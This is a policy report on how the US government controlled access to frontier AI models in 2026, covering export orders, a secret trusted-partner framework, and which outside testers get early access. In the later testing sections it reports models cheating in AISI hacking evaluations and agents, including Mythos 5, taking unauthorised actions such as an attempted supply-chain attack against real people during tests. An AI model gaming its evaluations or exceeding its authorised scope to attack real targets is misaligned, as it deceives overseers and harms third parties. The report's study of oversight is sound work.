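MLex's *Anthropic customer Legion LegalTech sues US to undo Fable 5, Mythos 5* (2026) reports that Legion argued the government had gone beyond the Export Control Reform Act, the Administrative Procedure Act and the International Emergency Economic Powers Act, the main law behind US sanctions. This was probably its most promising argument, because courts can hear a claim that the department exceeded its powers even in export-control cases. Legion also argued that Fable and its answers were informational materials, which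 the sanctions law protects. That argument would matter more if the department had relied on that law.

Lutnick withdrew the order a week after Legion sued. There appears to be no public report of a ruling or of how the case ended. The withdrawal restored Legion's access, and courts often decline to rule on an order that is no longer in effect. Legion could have argued that the dispute was still live because the department had expressly kept the option of reimposing the controls. Without a ruling, the department can still claim the same power over the next model, and a developer will again have to decide within hours whether to obey an order of doubtful legality.

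### The seven questions for the June order

1. Who decides? Lutnick signed every letter, which gives a clearer answer than either Anthropic or OpenAI offers. It is less clear who made the decision behind the signature. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent took part in the calls with Amodei, and National Cyber Director Sean Cairncross joined the later talks. Brennan Center's *Trump’s Chaotic AI and Cybersecurity Policy* (2026) noted that an executive order on AI security, signed ten days before the letter, had given Commerce only a consultative role in designing the government's tests.

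2. Are the criteria public? No. The department did not publish a standard for restricting a model, choosing the organisations in Annex A or restoring general access. The letter of 30 June did not define the circumstances that would bring the controls back.

3. Is there a decision record? The letters record the results, and Annex A records who got access, but the department published none of the reasoning. Kessler told Congress that the order had not gone through an interagency review and did not need one. The other departments therefore did not have to write down the reasons they would normally give for opposing a licence.

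4. Is there a use log? Anthropic was already keeping data from both models for 30 days by default. Its promise to report malicious activity gives the government some information from that log, but no information about how officials chose the organisations in Annex A.

5. Can a refused party appeal? Anthropic could apply for a licence under the first letter, and a refusal should have come with the usual reasons and right of appeal. None of the three letters is known to have offered a hearing or appeal to an organisation that was missing from Annex A, or to customers who lost Fable.

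6. When does access end? For organisations in Annex A, it could end whenever Lutnick chose. The restriction had no expiry date either. It ended after 18 days because Anthropic and the department reached an agreement, and if the talks had failed it could have continued indefinitely.

7. Who outside checks the decider, and with what sanctions? Congress and the courts could both examine the order, but neither is known to have changed it. On 18 June two Democrats and two Republicans in the House sent Lutnick twelve questions, in a letter published by the Office of Rep. Liccardo (2026). They asked for the technical evidence, the criteria for lifting the controls and the name of whoever would decide. They also asked whether the department had followed the interagency and public notice process that the 2018 law sets out for emerging technologies. They wanted answers by 26 June, the day Lutnick approved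 Annex A. When Kessler appeared before the House committee in July, the controls were already gone, and he told members that companies now knew BIS had "tools at our disposal" if they did not cooperate.

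## The White House framework for choosing trusted partners

On 2 June 2026, ten days before the Commerce Department restricted Anthropic's models, President Trump's Executive Order 14409 told officials to design a voluntary process for handling models of that kind. The government would see the most capable models early and help developers choose which other organisations, which the order calls trusted partners, got them before the public. Officials finished the detailed rules in August but did not publish them, so most of what outsiders know about them comes from people who spoke to reporters anonymously.

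### What the order says

Section 3 of the order, published in the Federal Register as *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), begins by defining which models it covers. It tells officials to develop a classified benchmarking process, meaning secret tests of how well a model can hack, and to set a threshold above which a model is a "covered frontier model". The director of the National Security Agency (NSA) makes "such a determination" after consulting several officials, including the national cyber director and the head of the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), which helps protect civilian networks. Read strictly, this lets the NSA director decide only where the threshold lies. A later clause lets developers ask "the Federal Government" whether a particular model is covered. It doesn't name the office that would respond, but whoever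 sets the threshold will largely determine the answer.

The developer of a covered model can then give the government access for up to 30 days. The order counts these days back from the date the developer plans to release the model to "other trusted partners". The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026) gives the same reading, though news reports often describe the period as the 30 days before public release. The trusted partners' early access comes afterwards, and the order sets no limit on its length. Under the order, a developer that finished a model on 1 March could share it with the government until the end of the month and then with trusted partners until June.

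The order gives little detail on how to choose partners. Developers are to "collaborate with the Federal Government to select" them, with the aim of promoting secure innovation and protecting critical infrastructure. It doesn't specify who proposes names, how an organisation applies, or who decides if the developer and the government disagree. A regional power company and a global investment bank could both claim to fit the stated aim. Another part of the order directs the Department of Homeland Security to help rural hospitals, community banks and local utilities get security tools, including covered models "where appropriate". That suggests the administration had in mind smaller organisations than most of Anthropic's launch partners, but the order doesn't require that any of them be selected.

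Under its final clause, section 3 does not authorise any mandatory licensing, preclearance or permit for new models. The law firm WilmerHale concluded in *New Executive Order Addressing Early Government Access to Frontier AI Models* (2026) that the government gained no veto over launches. However, the clause limits only what officials can do under section 3, so it is not a general ban on licensing. Another clause preserves agencies' powers under other laws, such as those the Commerce Department relied on for its June export order.

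The order also creates no right that anyone can enforce against the government. Presidents routinely include a clause saying so in executive orders. An organisation left off the list therefore can't sue on the ground that officials ignored the order, and would have to base its case on another law or the Constitution.

### GPT-5.6 as a trial run

OpenAI went through a version of this process before officials had finished the rules. It had been showing GPT-5.6 to the government for about a month when its chief executive, Sam Altman, told staff on 24 June that a small group of partners would get the model first. He said the government had asked for this, according to two people who spoke to The Information.

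Axios' *Trump administration asks OpenAI to limit next model release* (2026) reported that the request came from two White House offices, the national cyber director's and the Office of Science and Technology Policy. An unnamed source told Axios that the government intervened because the model had "Mythos-like" capability. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick also spoke to Altman that day. According to an unnamed source, he wanted to be sure that all the relevant parts of the government had tested and approved the model.

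OpenAI's own tests partly support the comparison with Mythos. *Previewing GPT‑5.6 Sol* reported that the strongest version of the model was competitive with Mythos Preview on ExploitBench, a hacking benchmark, while producing about a third as much output. But in tests on the browsers Chromium and Firefox, it found bugs and some building blocks of an attack but did not build a complete working exploit on its own. Officials had reason to want a closer look, though the results don't show that 20 companies was the right number to start with.

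The preview opened to about that many companies on 26 June. OpenAI described them as partners "whose participation has been shared with the government". According to Quartz (2026), Altman said more directly in a memo to staff that the government was approving access customer by customer. Axios' *OpenAI releases powerful new GPT-5.6 model under restrictions* (2026) also reported that the government had approved the companies. It added that OpenAI had thought it might need to stagger the release but had not expected officials to approve each customer.

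If OpenAI only told officials whom it had picked, the decision was OpenAI's alone. But the memo makes it more likely that officials could reject a company, in which case the government shared the decision. OpenAI's announcement did not name the companies or explain how officials had judged them. A company that wanted early access but didn't get it would not have known whether to complain to OpenAI or the White House.

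OpenAI accepted the limits as the quickest route to a wide release while officials worked out a repeatable process. But it publicly objected to making this kind of process the long-term default, saying it kept the best tools from users, including cyber defenders and partners abroad.

CAISI ran more tests for the government, and OpenAI's technical experts stayed in Washington to answer questions. Late on 7 July, OpenAI announced that the model would go on general release two days later. Axios' *Trump administration lifts restrictions on OpenAI's GPT 5.6* (2026), published on 8 July, cited one unnamed source who said the administration had given the company a green light. A White House official rejected that description, saying "No such permission is required or granted."

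The official was probably right that no law required permission. But the claim of a green light came from OpenAI as well as an anonymous source. *Altman says OpenAI made ‘many changes’ during talks with U.S.* (Smillie, 2026) reports that the company said it had received one from government leaders. If a company waits for an answer it doesn't legally need, it is waiting for permission in practice.

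Altman said that OpenAI had made "many changes" during the talks but didn't describe them, so outsiders can't tell whether the period of restricted access made the model safer or only gave officials time to become comfortable with it. He thought government testing was good as long as the process was "understandable, fair and quick". The preview was reasonably quick, at 13 days, but nobody published enough about it to judge whether it was fair.

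### What is known of the framework

A White House official said on 3 August that the framework had been ready by its 1 August deadline. Axios' *White House finalizes AI framework behind closed doors* reported that Anthropic, Google and OpenAI had commented on a draft. On 4 August, officials went through the finished version with a group of companies that also included Meta and Nvidia. Fortune (2026) reported that the companies at the meeting agreed to the arrangement.

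Three unnamed people told Axios that the White House did not plan to publish the framework (*White House plans to keep AI framework under wraps*). Most of what is known about its contents comes from Axios' *Inside Trump's AI framework*, which relied on unnamed people briefed on the meetings.

| Subject | Executive order | Framework, according to unnamed sources |
|---|---|---|
| Covered models | Hacking ability above a classified threshold | Closed models with state-of-the-art capabilities and national security risks |
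| Open models | Not mentioned | Excluded |
| Government access | Up to 30 days before release to other trusted partners | A 30-day review, preferably of a nearly finished model |
| Security during review | Protection against leaks, theft and insiders | High-security storage, limits on employees' access and detailed logs of who uses the model |
| Reviewers | The NSA director determines the threshold; several agencies design the process | Various officials, with no single office in charge |
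| Trusted partners | Developers and the government select them together | Unclear who qualifies |

The reported definition is vaguer than the order's and possibly broader. The order deals only with hacking, whereas a national security risk could also include help with biological weapons. Axios' sources said the framework does not clearly define "state-of-the-art" or "national security risk". Officials could use the classified threshold to make the definition more precise, but a developer that hasn't seen the threshold can't predict the result.

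The access logs would be a useful check on the reviewers. If a model's weights or a description of its weaknesses leaked during the 30 days, investigators could see who had used the model. The Congressional Research Service warns that collecting sensitive details about models in federal systems could attract attackers, a good reason to have both the logs and secure storage. Axios does not report who would keep or read the logs.

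The reported wording also leaves unclear whose employees would face limits. The rule could apply to government staff, which would protect the developer's secrets, or to the developer's own staff, which would be much more intrusive because the company could not freely use its new model while the government examined it. The first reading better fits the order, which demands safeguards against insiders.

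*White House AI vetting plan to exempt lower-cost ‘open’ models* (Dahlkamp, Bordelon and Haslett, 2026) also reported the exemption for open models. The exemption makes practical sense, since nobody can keep a list of approved users for a model that anyone can download. But under the reported definition, a developer could avoid the framework by planning to publish its model's weights, which it could never recall. The exemption also limits what the list can achieve, because a trusted partner's head start is of little use once attackers can download a comparable model. In July the Chinese company Moonshot unveiled Kimi K3, which CNBC said had largely caught up with Fable and GPT-5.6.

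### Gold Eagle and the July reports

The order also created a clearinghouse for software flaws, which the White House (2026) launched in July under the name Gold Eagle. The Treasury manages it with help from CISA and the Pentagon. Organisations report flaws that AI models have found, and Gold Eagle checks that they are real, removes duplicates, and sends the most urgent ones to the people who can fix them. A senior official told reporters that its staff can also use closed models, including Mythos, to look for flaws (CyberScoop, *White House details ‘Gold Eagle’ clearinghouse for AI cyber threats*).

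CNBC published *The Trump administration is now dictating access to frontier AI models* in the same week. Two unnamed people supported its general claim that officials were choosing the recipients, but only one said Gold Eagle would put the White House in charge of approving them. CNBC also quoted one person as saying future rollouts would need explicit government approval of each partner, which left Project Glasswing and Daybreak in doubt. The Next Web's *The White House is now deciding who gets access* then summarised the story with more certainty than CNBC's sourcing justified.

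The evidence that officials influence the choice of recipients is fairly strong, because the order gives them a part in it and Altman's memo described them approving customers. The evidence that they do so through Gold Eagle is weak, because neither the order nor the launch announcement gives the clearinghouse that role. In September, the law firm Wiley Rein, drawing partly on CISA's guidance, described Gold Eagle as a system for receiving and sorting reports of flaws (*AI-Driven Vulnerability Sharing* (2026)). The Treasury and the national cyber director have a role in both programmes, which may explain the confusion between them.

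A water company can apply to join Gold Eagle by emailing an address that WaterISAC's *White House Launches Gold Eagle AI Clearinghouse for Cybersecurity Vulnerability Coordination* gives its members. Joining would let the company receive warnings about flaws in its software, but nothing published suggests that it would also let the company use Mythos to search for them.

A White House official told CNBC that "decisions on timing and scope of releases rest entirely with the companies". If "scope" includes the choice of early users, the statement is hard to reconcile with an order under which the government helps to select them. If "scope" covers only the move to general release, the official did not answer CNBC's main claim.

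### How selection works now

There appears to be no published procedure for becoming a trusted partner. In September, The Information's *Confusion Reigns Over White House’s AI Whitelist* suggested that membership might be "one of the hottest tickets in corporate America" and reported that people outside the administration were confused about the programme. The framework was still unpublished on 13 October, when Conner's *The Many Open Questions* (2026) listed what remained unknown, including which models the framework covered and who had been able to read it.

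The release of GPT-6 Astra in early September gives some idea of how the choice of partners works in practice. Altman called the government's voluntary review of the model a "productive process", according to Axios' *Altman raises stakes on government scrutiny as AI advances* (2026). OpenAI then gave Astra to a limited set of already vetted organisations in its Daybreak programme, with paying customers due to follow within days (Axios' *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts* (2026)). Neither report makes clear whether officials approved each organisation.

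Anthropic reviews applications for its most sensitive tier together with the government, and it initially limited Mythos 5.1 to a set of US organisations. Most likely, developers propose organisations they already know and officials can object. If so, a hospital that wants early access should start by applying to a developer, and its chances would depend heavily on whether it is already a customer.

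Foreign organisations have even less information. Axios' *Trump puts allies on notice* (2026) reported in July that the administration was keeping allies from the most powerful models. In August it was unclear whether any foreign government could be a trusted partner. The European Union declined to comment to Axios, and the United Kingdom did not reply. In October, Conner still listed as an open question whether the framework prevented developers from sharing models with foreign governments.

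### Licensing without a licence

Adam Conner, vice president for technology policy at the left-leaning Center for American Progress, argues in *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* that the voluntary system amounts to a licensing system. He grants that no single step creates one, but he thinks the steps together let the president decide what standards a model must meet, who gets it early and when the public can have it. Congress passed no law that explicitly gives the president this authority.

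Critics on the right reached a similar view earlier. The Foundation for American Innovation's *What Should Be Done* (2026), published on the day of the GPT-5.6 preview, called the arrangement "de facto involuntary licensing" and said that nobody, including the administration, knew the requirements. Axios' *AI access fight divides Trump's tech allies* (2026) reported that David Sacks, who had given the administration's side of the dispute with Anthropic, warned that restricting access could undercut Trump's own strategy for winning the AI race.

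The disagreement is about whether a developer can safely refuse. According to Fortune (2026), OpenAI called its own case voluntary, in contrast to Anthropic's. Nobody ordered OpenAI to limit GPT-5.6. But by Sacks's account, officials had turned to export controls two weeks earlier because Anthropic refused a request to fix or withdraw a model. A competitor could reasonably conclude that it might face the same treatment, which makes Conner's description of the June events persuasive. It is less certain that the same pressure has applied to every release since, because Altman described the later review of Astra in friendly terms and developers have their own reasons to want the government's help with testing.

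A formal licence would in some ways be better for developers and their customers. When BIS refuses an export licence, it normally has to give reasons and allow an appeal. The White House says it grants no permission, so it never has to acknowledge a refusal. The clause disclaiming licensing was presumably meant to reassure developers, but it also leaves them without the procedures that usually come with a licence.

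Conner accepts that the government may sometimes need to restrict a dangerous model, and that another administration might have acted against Mythos too. But he objects to a president having this power alone and in secret. He wants Congress to provide a clear, temporary power to restrict such models, with mandatory disclosure and access to the courts.

### Favouritism and the case for publishing

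Conner imagines an administration that makes the Republican National Committee a trusted partner shortly before an election and leaves out its Democratic counterpart. He also imagines a president who holds back one company's model but allows the release of another's because his family has invested in that company. Conner does not claim that either has happened, but because the rules are unpublished, outsiders have no way to rule such decisions out.

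Less dramatic favouritism is more likely. Officials could prefer companies they already deal with, or ones that have praised the administration, without anyone planning to reward them. If the White House published the list and the criteria, a reporter could check whether political donors had been chosen more often than similar companies that gave nothing. At present, a company that suspects unfair treatment may be unable to find out whether a competitor is on the list.

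In September, more than 25 organisations from the left and right asked the White House to publish the framework. The group, led by Americans for Responsible Innovation and the Center for Democracy and Technology, argued that secrecy entrenches the biggest developers, as Stan reported. A smaller developer that learns late in training that its model is covered may have to postpone a launch it has already promised to customers, whereas the companies at the August meeting can plan for the delay. Several senators have also written to the administration asking for information, according to Conner.

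### The case for secrecy and for government involvement

The White House has given little public explanation for keeping the framework private. The order classifies the tests and the threshold, but not the framework. When Axios asked about this, an official replied that being unclassified did not mean "we are going to broadcast them to everyone", which states the policy without explaining it.

There are better reasons to keep parts of the system secret. If the government published its hacking tests, a developer could train a model to score just below the threshold without making it less dangerous. The tests might also reveal which kinds of attack worry the NSA most. Naming every partner could also point attackers to targets, as with Glasswing.

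These reasons justify withholding the tests, the threshold and perhaps some names, but not which office decides, what kinds of organisation qualify, how long the partner stage can last or how to ask for reconsideration. BIS publishes rules of this kind for export licences while keeping the applications confidential. The White House could do the same and show the full list to congressional committees in private.

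The case for involving the government at all is stronger. The NSA may know that a foreign intelligence service has broken into a company's network, which the developer could not discover. Officials can also compare the needs of water, power and hospital systems across the country. A developer knows its own customers best, and CNBC noted that Anthropic and OpenAI had often given their strongest models to major corporate clients. A public authority could correct that commercial bias.

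But the government has its own interests, as the administration's April complaint about computing power for Mythos showed. According to the Congressional Research Service, a presidential memorandum issued three days after the order told national security agencies to work with industry to make the most advanced models broadly available to their staff. An agency that competes with hospitals for computing power should not decide alone how many of them can share it.

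Anton Leicht, who writes about AI policy, is more charitable about officials' motives. In *Locked Down*, he describes the restrictions as "neither Machiavellian nor malicious" and attributes them partly to hurried improvisation by the executive branch. That fits the summer's events reasonably well, since officials were approving GPT-5.6 customers more than a month before they finished the framework. But improvisation had become a weaker excuse by October, when there were still no published rules.

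### The seven questions for the trusted partner framework

1. Who decides? The NSA director determines the threshold for covered models. The government and the developer choose the partners together, but the order names no office for this and no way to settle a disagreement. Two White House offices and the commerce secretary were involved in limiting GPT-5.6, and Altman also dealt with the treasury secretary. An excluded company would have trouble finding the right person to ask.

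2. Are the criteria public? No. The order gives only a general aim for choosing partners, and the White House has shown the framework to selected companies. This is less than an applicant can learn from Anthropic's security programme or the export regulations.

3. Is there a decision record? The order does not require one, and nothing reported about the framework mentions one. Officials who approved GPT-5.6 customers individually must have communicated their answers somehow, but a list of approved names would not explain the choices or show who was left out.

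4. Is there a use log? Unnamed sources describe detailed logs of who uses a model during the government's review. These may help to catch a leak by a reviewer. They are not known to cover trusted partners, whose use the developer can monitor under its own rules.

5. Can a refused party appeal? The order provides no appeal and creates no enforceable rights. An organisation could try to sue under another law, but it would first have to show that an official had made a decision about it, while the White House maintains that companies decide the scope of their releases.

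6. When does access end? The government's early access lasts up to 30 days. The order sets no limit on the partners' head start or on how long a model remains covered. If the framework really does depend on a model being state of the art, older models should eventually drop out, but only if someone reviews the designation.

7. Who outside checks the decider, and with what sanctions? The order gives no outside body this job. Congress can demand documents, hold hearings or change the law, and the senators' letter was a first step. By mid-October, neither that letter nor the coalition's had persuaded the White House to publish the framework.

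## Early access for government testers and outside researchers

Under the White House framework, the US government can have a covered model for up to 30 days before other trusted partners receive it. Government testers worked with unreleased models before the framework, chiefly at CAISI in the United States and the UK AI Security Institute (AISI). Both rely on developers to cooperate voluntarily. So do the private firms, non-profits and academics who test models, but these outside testers have less to offer in return. The public learns about a model's dangers largely from government and outside testers, so whoever chooses the testers influences what the public finds out.

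### What AISI learned with the safeguards off

On 1 December 2026 AISI reported how well three OpenAI models could break into Zero Energy, a simulated company network. AISI's *Cyber Testing of GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6 Astra* (2026) reports that the network had been through a security review and contained no deliberately planted way in. AISI disabled the models' hacking safeguards for the test. GPT-6.2 Astra broke in on all 12 attempts without human help, according to Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026). Its fastest run took 5 hours 18 minutes and about $50 of computing. The older GPT-5.6 Sol never succeeded, according to AISI's accompanying blog post, *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy*.

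With the safeguards on, the test might have measured only how often the models refused. Disabling the safeguards also made the comparison between models fairer, because a capable model that often refuses can score worse than a weaker one that doesn't.

GPT-6.2 Astra might not do as well against a company with an alert security team, because nobody was defending the test network and a setup error gave the model a head start. The test also doesn't show what the public version can do, since that version has its safeguards on. The result was still serious enough for Britain's National Cyber Security Centre to tell organisations to reassess their resilience now, Constantin (2026) reported in *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours*.

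Testers need enough computing power as well as a version that doesn't refuse. AISI has found that models can do more with more computing power, so a tester with a small allowance may underestimate the danger. Testers also have to read what a model did as well as its score, because AISI has found cheating in all of its hacking evaluations. They may need access more than once. AISI tested Claude Mythos Preview before Anthropic deployed it, then received a newer version, which became the first model to complete both of the simulated networks AISI had at the time.

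A second tester can also change how risky a model appears. *Assessing GPT-6 Astra*, by the private evaluation company Irregular, concluded that the model could pose a meaningful risk to real systems but had not successfully attacked fully hardened targets. AISI later found that the same model could break into Zero Energy. The findings may be compatible, since testers can mean different things by a hardened target, but someone who read only one report would get a different idea of the risk depending on which one it was.

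### What the access agreements disclose

The US institute signed memorandums with OpenAI and Anthropic in 2024 that gave it access to new models before and after release, according to Communications of the ACM's *OpenAI, Anthropic to Share their Models with the U.S. Government*. The institute, by then renamed CAISI, announced agreements with three more developers on 5 May 2026. Axios' *U.S. ramps up frontier AI testing as White House pivots toward safety* (2026) reported that the older agreements were still in force, with updated terms.

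| Date | Parties | Announced purpose |
|---|---|---|
| April 2024 | UK and US institutes | Joint tests, shared research and shared access to models |
| 2024 | US institute with OpenAI and Anthropic | Access before and after public release |
| December 2025 | AISI with Google DeepMind | Research partnership |
| May 2026 | CAISI with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI | Tests before and after release, and research |
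| May 2026 | AISI with Microsoft | Tests of dangerous abilities and safeguards, and research on society's resilience |

*CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing*, published by CAISI's parent agency, NIST, reported that the centre had completed more than 40 evaluations, some on unreleased models. Developers frequently gave it versions with reduced or removed safeguards. The agreements also allow tests in classified environments, and evaluators from across the government may take part. This lets specialists in nuclear or biological weapons examine a model without revealing secrets to the developer. A developer that gives CAISI a model may therefore also be giving it to several other agencies.

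The announcement does not explain how the government must store a model, what it has to keep confidential, whether a developer can veto publication, how long the agreements last or how either side can end them. *US to evaluate upcoming models* also noted that the administration had not disclosed the agreements' details. Some secrecy about test methods is reasonable, but disclosing an expiry date or a rule on publication would not help an attacker. Without knowing those terms, outsiders can't tell whether a developer that dislikes a finding can suppress it or stop cooperating.

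The British government has published more. Its 2025 memorandums with Anthropic and OpenAI are public but not legally binding. They describe broad cooperation and don't entitle AISI to access any particular model. AISI calls its security work with the two companies voluntary.

The two institutes now differ more sharply in what they publish. In June 2026 the Trump administration reportedly ordered CAISI, the US institute, to stop publishing reports on leading models' capabilities (Hsiao, 2026, *Trump administration reportedly halts public AI capability reports amid national security push*, citing an American newspaper). AISI has continued to publish, and in July it posted a joint assessment with CAISI of the Chinese model Kimi K3. The assessment found that Kimi trailed the leading closed American models at hacking. One report doesn't prove bias, but a government's testing is of little use to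 the public if the government publishes only results that favor its own industry.

The silence already matters to access decisions, because outsiders can't check the CAISI analysis that Jeffrey Kessler cited to defend the June export order.

CAISI's independence is also in doubt. In the autumn the administration renamed it the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence. ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026) reported in November that it had no permanent leader and that its officials had recently been asked to report informally to a White House office. According to Reuters' *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* (2026), three senior officials were to report to the national cyber director, Sean Cairncross, and to Michael Kratsios, who heads the Office of Science and Technology Policy. Both men's offices had asked OpenAI to limit the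 release of GPT-5.6, so they would be supervising the people whose findings could justify or undermine such restrictions.

Some people favour the move because a centre close to the president might get more attention and money. The centre receives $10 million a year, about an eighth of AISI's budget. More money would improve the tests, but it wouldn't help the public judge them unless the centre began to publish again.

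### The US request to test models first

On 24 September 2026 Politico reported that the White House had asked OpenAI and Anthropic not to share new models with AISI until the US government had tested them. *White House wants US review before UK AI Security Institute tests* (Stan, 2026) summarised the report and added that a British official had confirmed it to Bloomberg. The request came from Cairncross's office. A senior official told Politico that the administration wanted to secure US systems before partners received the models. "Because they're American companies," the official explained, and said this had been the policy for every new frontier model.

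A government has some reason to want a head start, since each additional institution that tests a model might leak the flaws it finds before agencies have repaired their systems. But Britain's AISI had tested Mythos Preview before its deployment in April, so an American review did not have to exclude a British one. The American and British institutes had also tested models together in 2024, before those models were released.

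When governments test a model one after another, the later ones can be effectively excluded. Suppose a developer finishes a model on 1 March, the US government reviews it until 30 March, and the developer plans to launch on 2 April. AISI would then have two or three days to test it. That might be enough for a short hacking test, but not for repeating the test after the developer changed the safeguards. The developer could postpone the launch, but it would lose sales while its competitors caught up.

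Anthropic appeared to have complied. It had not given AISI Mythos 5.1, and said it was working with the government to give domestic and international partners access as quickly as possible. Kelly (2026) reported in *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models* that this was the second time in a month that Anthropic had declined to submit a model to AISI. Henry de Zoete, AISI's director, acknowledged the lack of access. It is unclear how much of this decision was Anthropic's and how much was the White House's, and an ally would need to know that to complain to the right party.

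On 11 October the Telegraph reported that the administration had reversed the restriction and that developers could again give AISI early access without getting into trouble with Washington. Representatives of Trump, OpenAI and Anthropic did not immediately comment, according to The Straits Times' *US reverses course on Britain’s testing of AI models* (2026). In November OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra, and by the end of the month AISI had tested it with its safeguards off. AISI therefore has deep access to at least one developer's newest model, though its summary of the test does not mention whether that access began before the release.

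### What an ally can do about it

Britain had no obvious legal remedy. Its 2024 agreement with the United States provided for sharing access to models but did not stop the White House from making the request. AISI's access depends on developers' goodwill, and a developer that sells to the US government and needs its approval for other things will usually give more weight to a US request than to a British one.

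Political pressure may have worked instead. None of the reports establishes why the administration changed its mind, but Britain had something to offer, because AISI is much better funded than its American counterpart and tests the same companies' models. *UK to call for AI security as White House reverses ban* (Butcher, 2026) called the reversal a big win for Britain and reported that Britain was preparing to push for international regulation. Few other allies have a testing institute whose loss would matter to the US government. Australia's agreement with AISI covers good evaluation practice and sharing research findings, so Australia can learn from British tests but apparently gets no access to the models.

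The European Union has stronger legal powers on paper. Its AI Act allows the European Commission to evaluate a general-purpose model and demand access to it. If the developer refuses, the Commission can fine it up to 3% of its worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. However, the law applies to models placed on the EU market. The Commission could examine the public version of Fable, but it would struggle to demand access to a model that Anthropic offers only to organisations in the United States. The law also gives the Commission no right to test a model before release. A developer that fears an inspection could keep a model out of Europe for longer, which would leave European defenders worse off.

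An ally would gain more from a modest agreement made in advance. Washington could promise to explain any delay, limit it to a fixed number of days, and let AISI test at the same time unless there was a specific security problem. That would protect the US government's head start in an emergency without requiring negotiations over every release.

### Who chooses independent evaluators

Developers also choose most of their private testers. METR, a non-profit in California, has evaluated unreleased models for both OpenAI and Anthropic, which it could do only because they gave it access. A company has a reason to choose a competent evaluator, since a test by an unknown one would not reassure anyone. But it can also avoid evaluators that have embarrassed it, set a deadline too short for difficult tests, or withhold the version of the model that would reveal the most.

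An evaluator that depends on a developer for access has a conflict of interest even if the developer doesn't pay it. METR, for example, can't do much of its work without access to the next model, so a harsh report could put that work at risk. METR has said that it doesn't take payment from developers for its evaluations, which removes the most obvious conflict, though it has accepted free use of their models.

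Contracts can affect what an evaluator publishes. In its 2025 report on OpenAI's GPT-5, METR disclosed that it had worked under a non-disclosure agreement and that OpenAI's communications and legal staff had to approve the report, which it said was not true of its other published reports. OpenAI had shared sensitive information about the model, so it had a reason to check for trade secrets. A narrower clause could have let the company remove those secrets but not change the conclusions. METR's disclosure let readers take OpenAI's influence into account, which they can't do when a contract forbids the evaluator to reveal that the contract exists.

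### Protection for researchers nobody invited

Many researchers test models through ordinary accounts. Developers' terms of service often forbid attempts to get around safeguards, which safety researchers may need to make. A developer can close the account of a researcher who tries, and some researchers also fear a lawsuit under computer misuse or copyright law.

*A Safe Harbor for AI Evaluation and Red Teaming* (Longpre, Kapoor and colleagues, 2024) proposed that developers promise not to sue people who do research in good faith and follow rules for disclosing what they find, and not to suspend their accounts for that research. Since a criminal could also claim to be a researcher, the paper suggested that universities or other independent bodies could vet applicants. This would also reduce the conflict of interest, because developers would no longer choose who tests their models. The paper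 also suggested that a developer should at least give reasons for a suspension and hear an appeal.

A later paper by Longpre and colleagues, *In-House Evaluation Is Not Enough* (2025), proposed standard reports for flaws in AI systems, disclosure programmes that cover more than conventional security bugs, and a centre to pass each report to everyone it affects. The centre matters because a trick that defeats one company's safeguards often works on another's, and a researcher who reports it to only one company leaves the others exposed.

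These protections have been adopted only in part. In 2024 US copyright officials declined to exempt this kind of research from the ban on bypassing digital locks, partly because they thought the obstacles came from companies' control of their own platforms. That left researchers relying mostly on developers' promises for protection. The EU's 2025 code of practice for general-purpose AI goes further. Developers that sign it, including OpenAI and Anthropic, agree to give an adequate number of independent evaluators free access to their riskiest models, including the versions with the fewest safeguards. They must publish their criteria for choosing evaluators and may not retaliate against those who follow the rules.

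The code probably comes closer than any other existing text to giving outside testers a right of access. But it is voluntary, it mostly concerns models already on the market, and the developer decides who meets its criteria. It does little for a researcher who wants to examine a model before release, when the findings could still affect whether the public gets it.

### The risk of admitting more testers

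Developers can reply that each new tester is another way for a model, or a dangerous finding, to escape. AISI's experience partly supports them. In 2026 it disclosed that AI agents had taken sustained, unauthorised action against real people and organisations during routine hacking tests. AISI had run seven models 122 times on two simulated networks. It had switched off the developers' filters and allowed the agents to use the internet, because a human attacker would have both advantages. AISI later examined why one of the models, Mythos 5, had attempted a supply-chain attack, which reaches a target through software the target depends on.

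AISI was a well-funded government institute with experienced staff, and a small university laboratory might have done worse or failed to notice the incident. Afterwards, AISI tightened the security of its test systems and acknowledged that more work remained. Before switching off a model's safeguards, a developer could fairly ask any tester to show similar precautions. The public learned of the incident from AISI, whereas a private evaluator with a strict non-disclosure agreement might have been unable to reveal it.

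But the risk depends heavily on the kind of access. A tester who works through an API can't leak the weights, although a thief could steal the tester's login or results. Many useful studies don't need weaker safeguards. AISI has studied whether models flatter users and whether they admit to being AI when asked, and outside researchers could investigate both with ordinary accounts that are protected from suspension. The danger of leaks is therefore a good reason to be selective about who can use versions that will help with an attack, but not to limit all outside research to a few invited organisations.

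If a small group of testers all use the same methods, they may all miss the same dangerous ability, which would then reach the public. Developers could add some variety by letting an independent body choose one or two testers for each major model, who would follow the same security rules as the others.

### The seven questions for testers' access

1. Who decides? The developer does, but Washington has influenced the order in which governments get access. In the case of Mythos 5.1, reports identify the White House office that made the request but not who at Anthropic agreed to it.

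2. Are the criteria public? For governments there are agreements but no published rules on which models a tester will see. Academic access programmes usually publish who is eligible. A developer that invites an evaluator before release need not explain the choice, although the EU code requires published criteria for later access.

3. Is there a decision record? CAISI has given a total for its evaluations, but there is no public list of the models it tested or of those that developers declined to submit. The US request to hold models back from AISI became public because officials spoke to reporters.

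4. Is there a use log? AISI studies transcripts of what AI agents do during its tests. The announcement of CAISI's agreements does not mention logs or who could read them, which matters more there because several agencies may use the same model.

5. Can a refused party appeal? AISI had no formal appeal and regained access after the White House changed its position. An evaluator that a developer doesn't invite can only ask again. The appeals that Longpre and colleagues proposed would mainly help researchers who already have accounts.

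6. When does access end? CAISI's announcement gives no end date for its agreements. Access can stop without any fault on the tester's part, as AISI found in June when the export order led Anthropic to switch off Fable and Mythos. A tester should also have to delete any copy of a model when its work ends, but the announcement doesn't mention this either.

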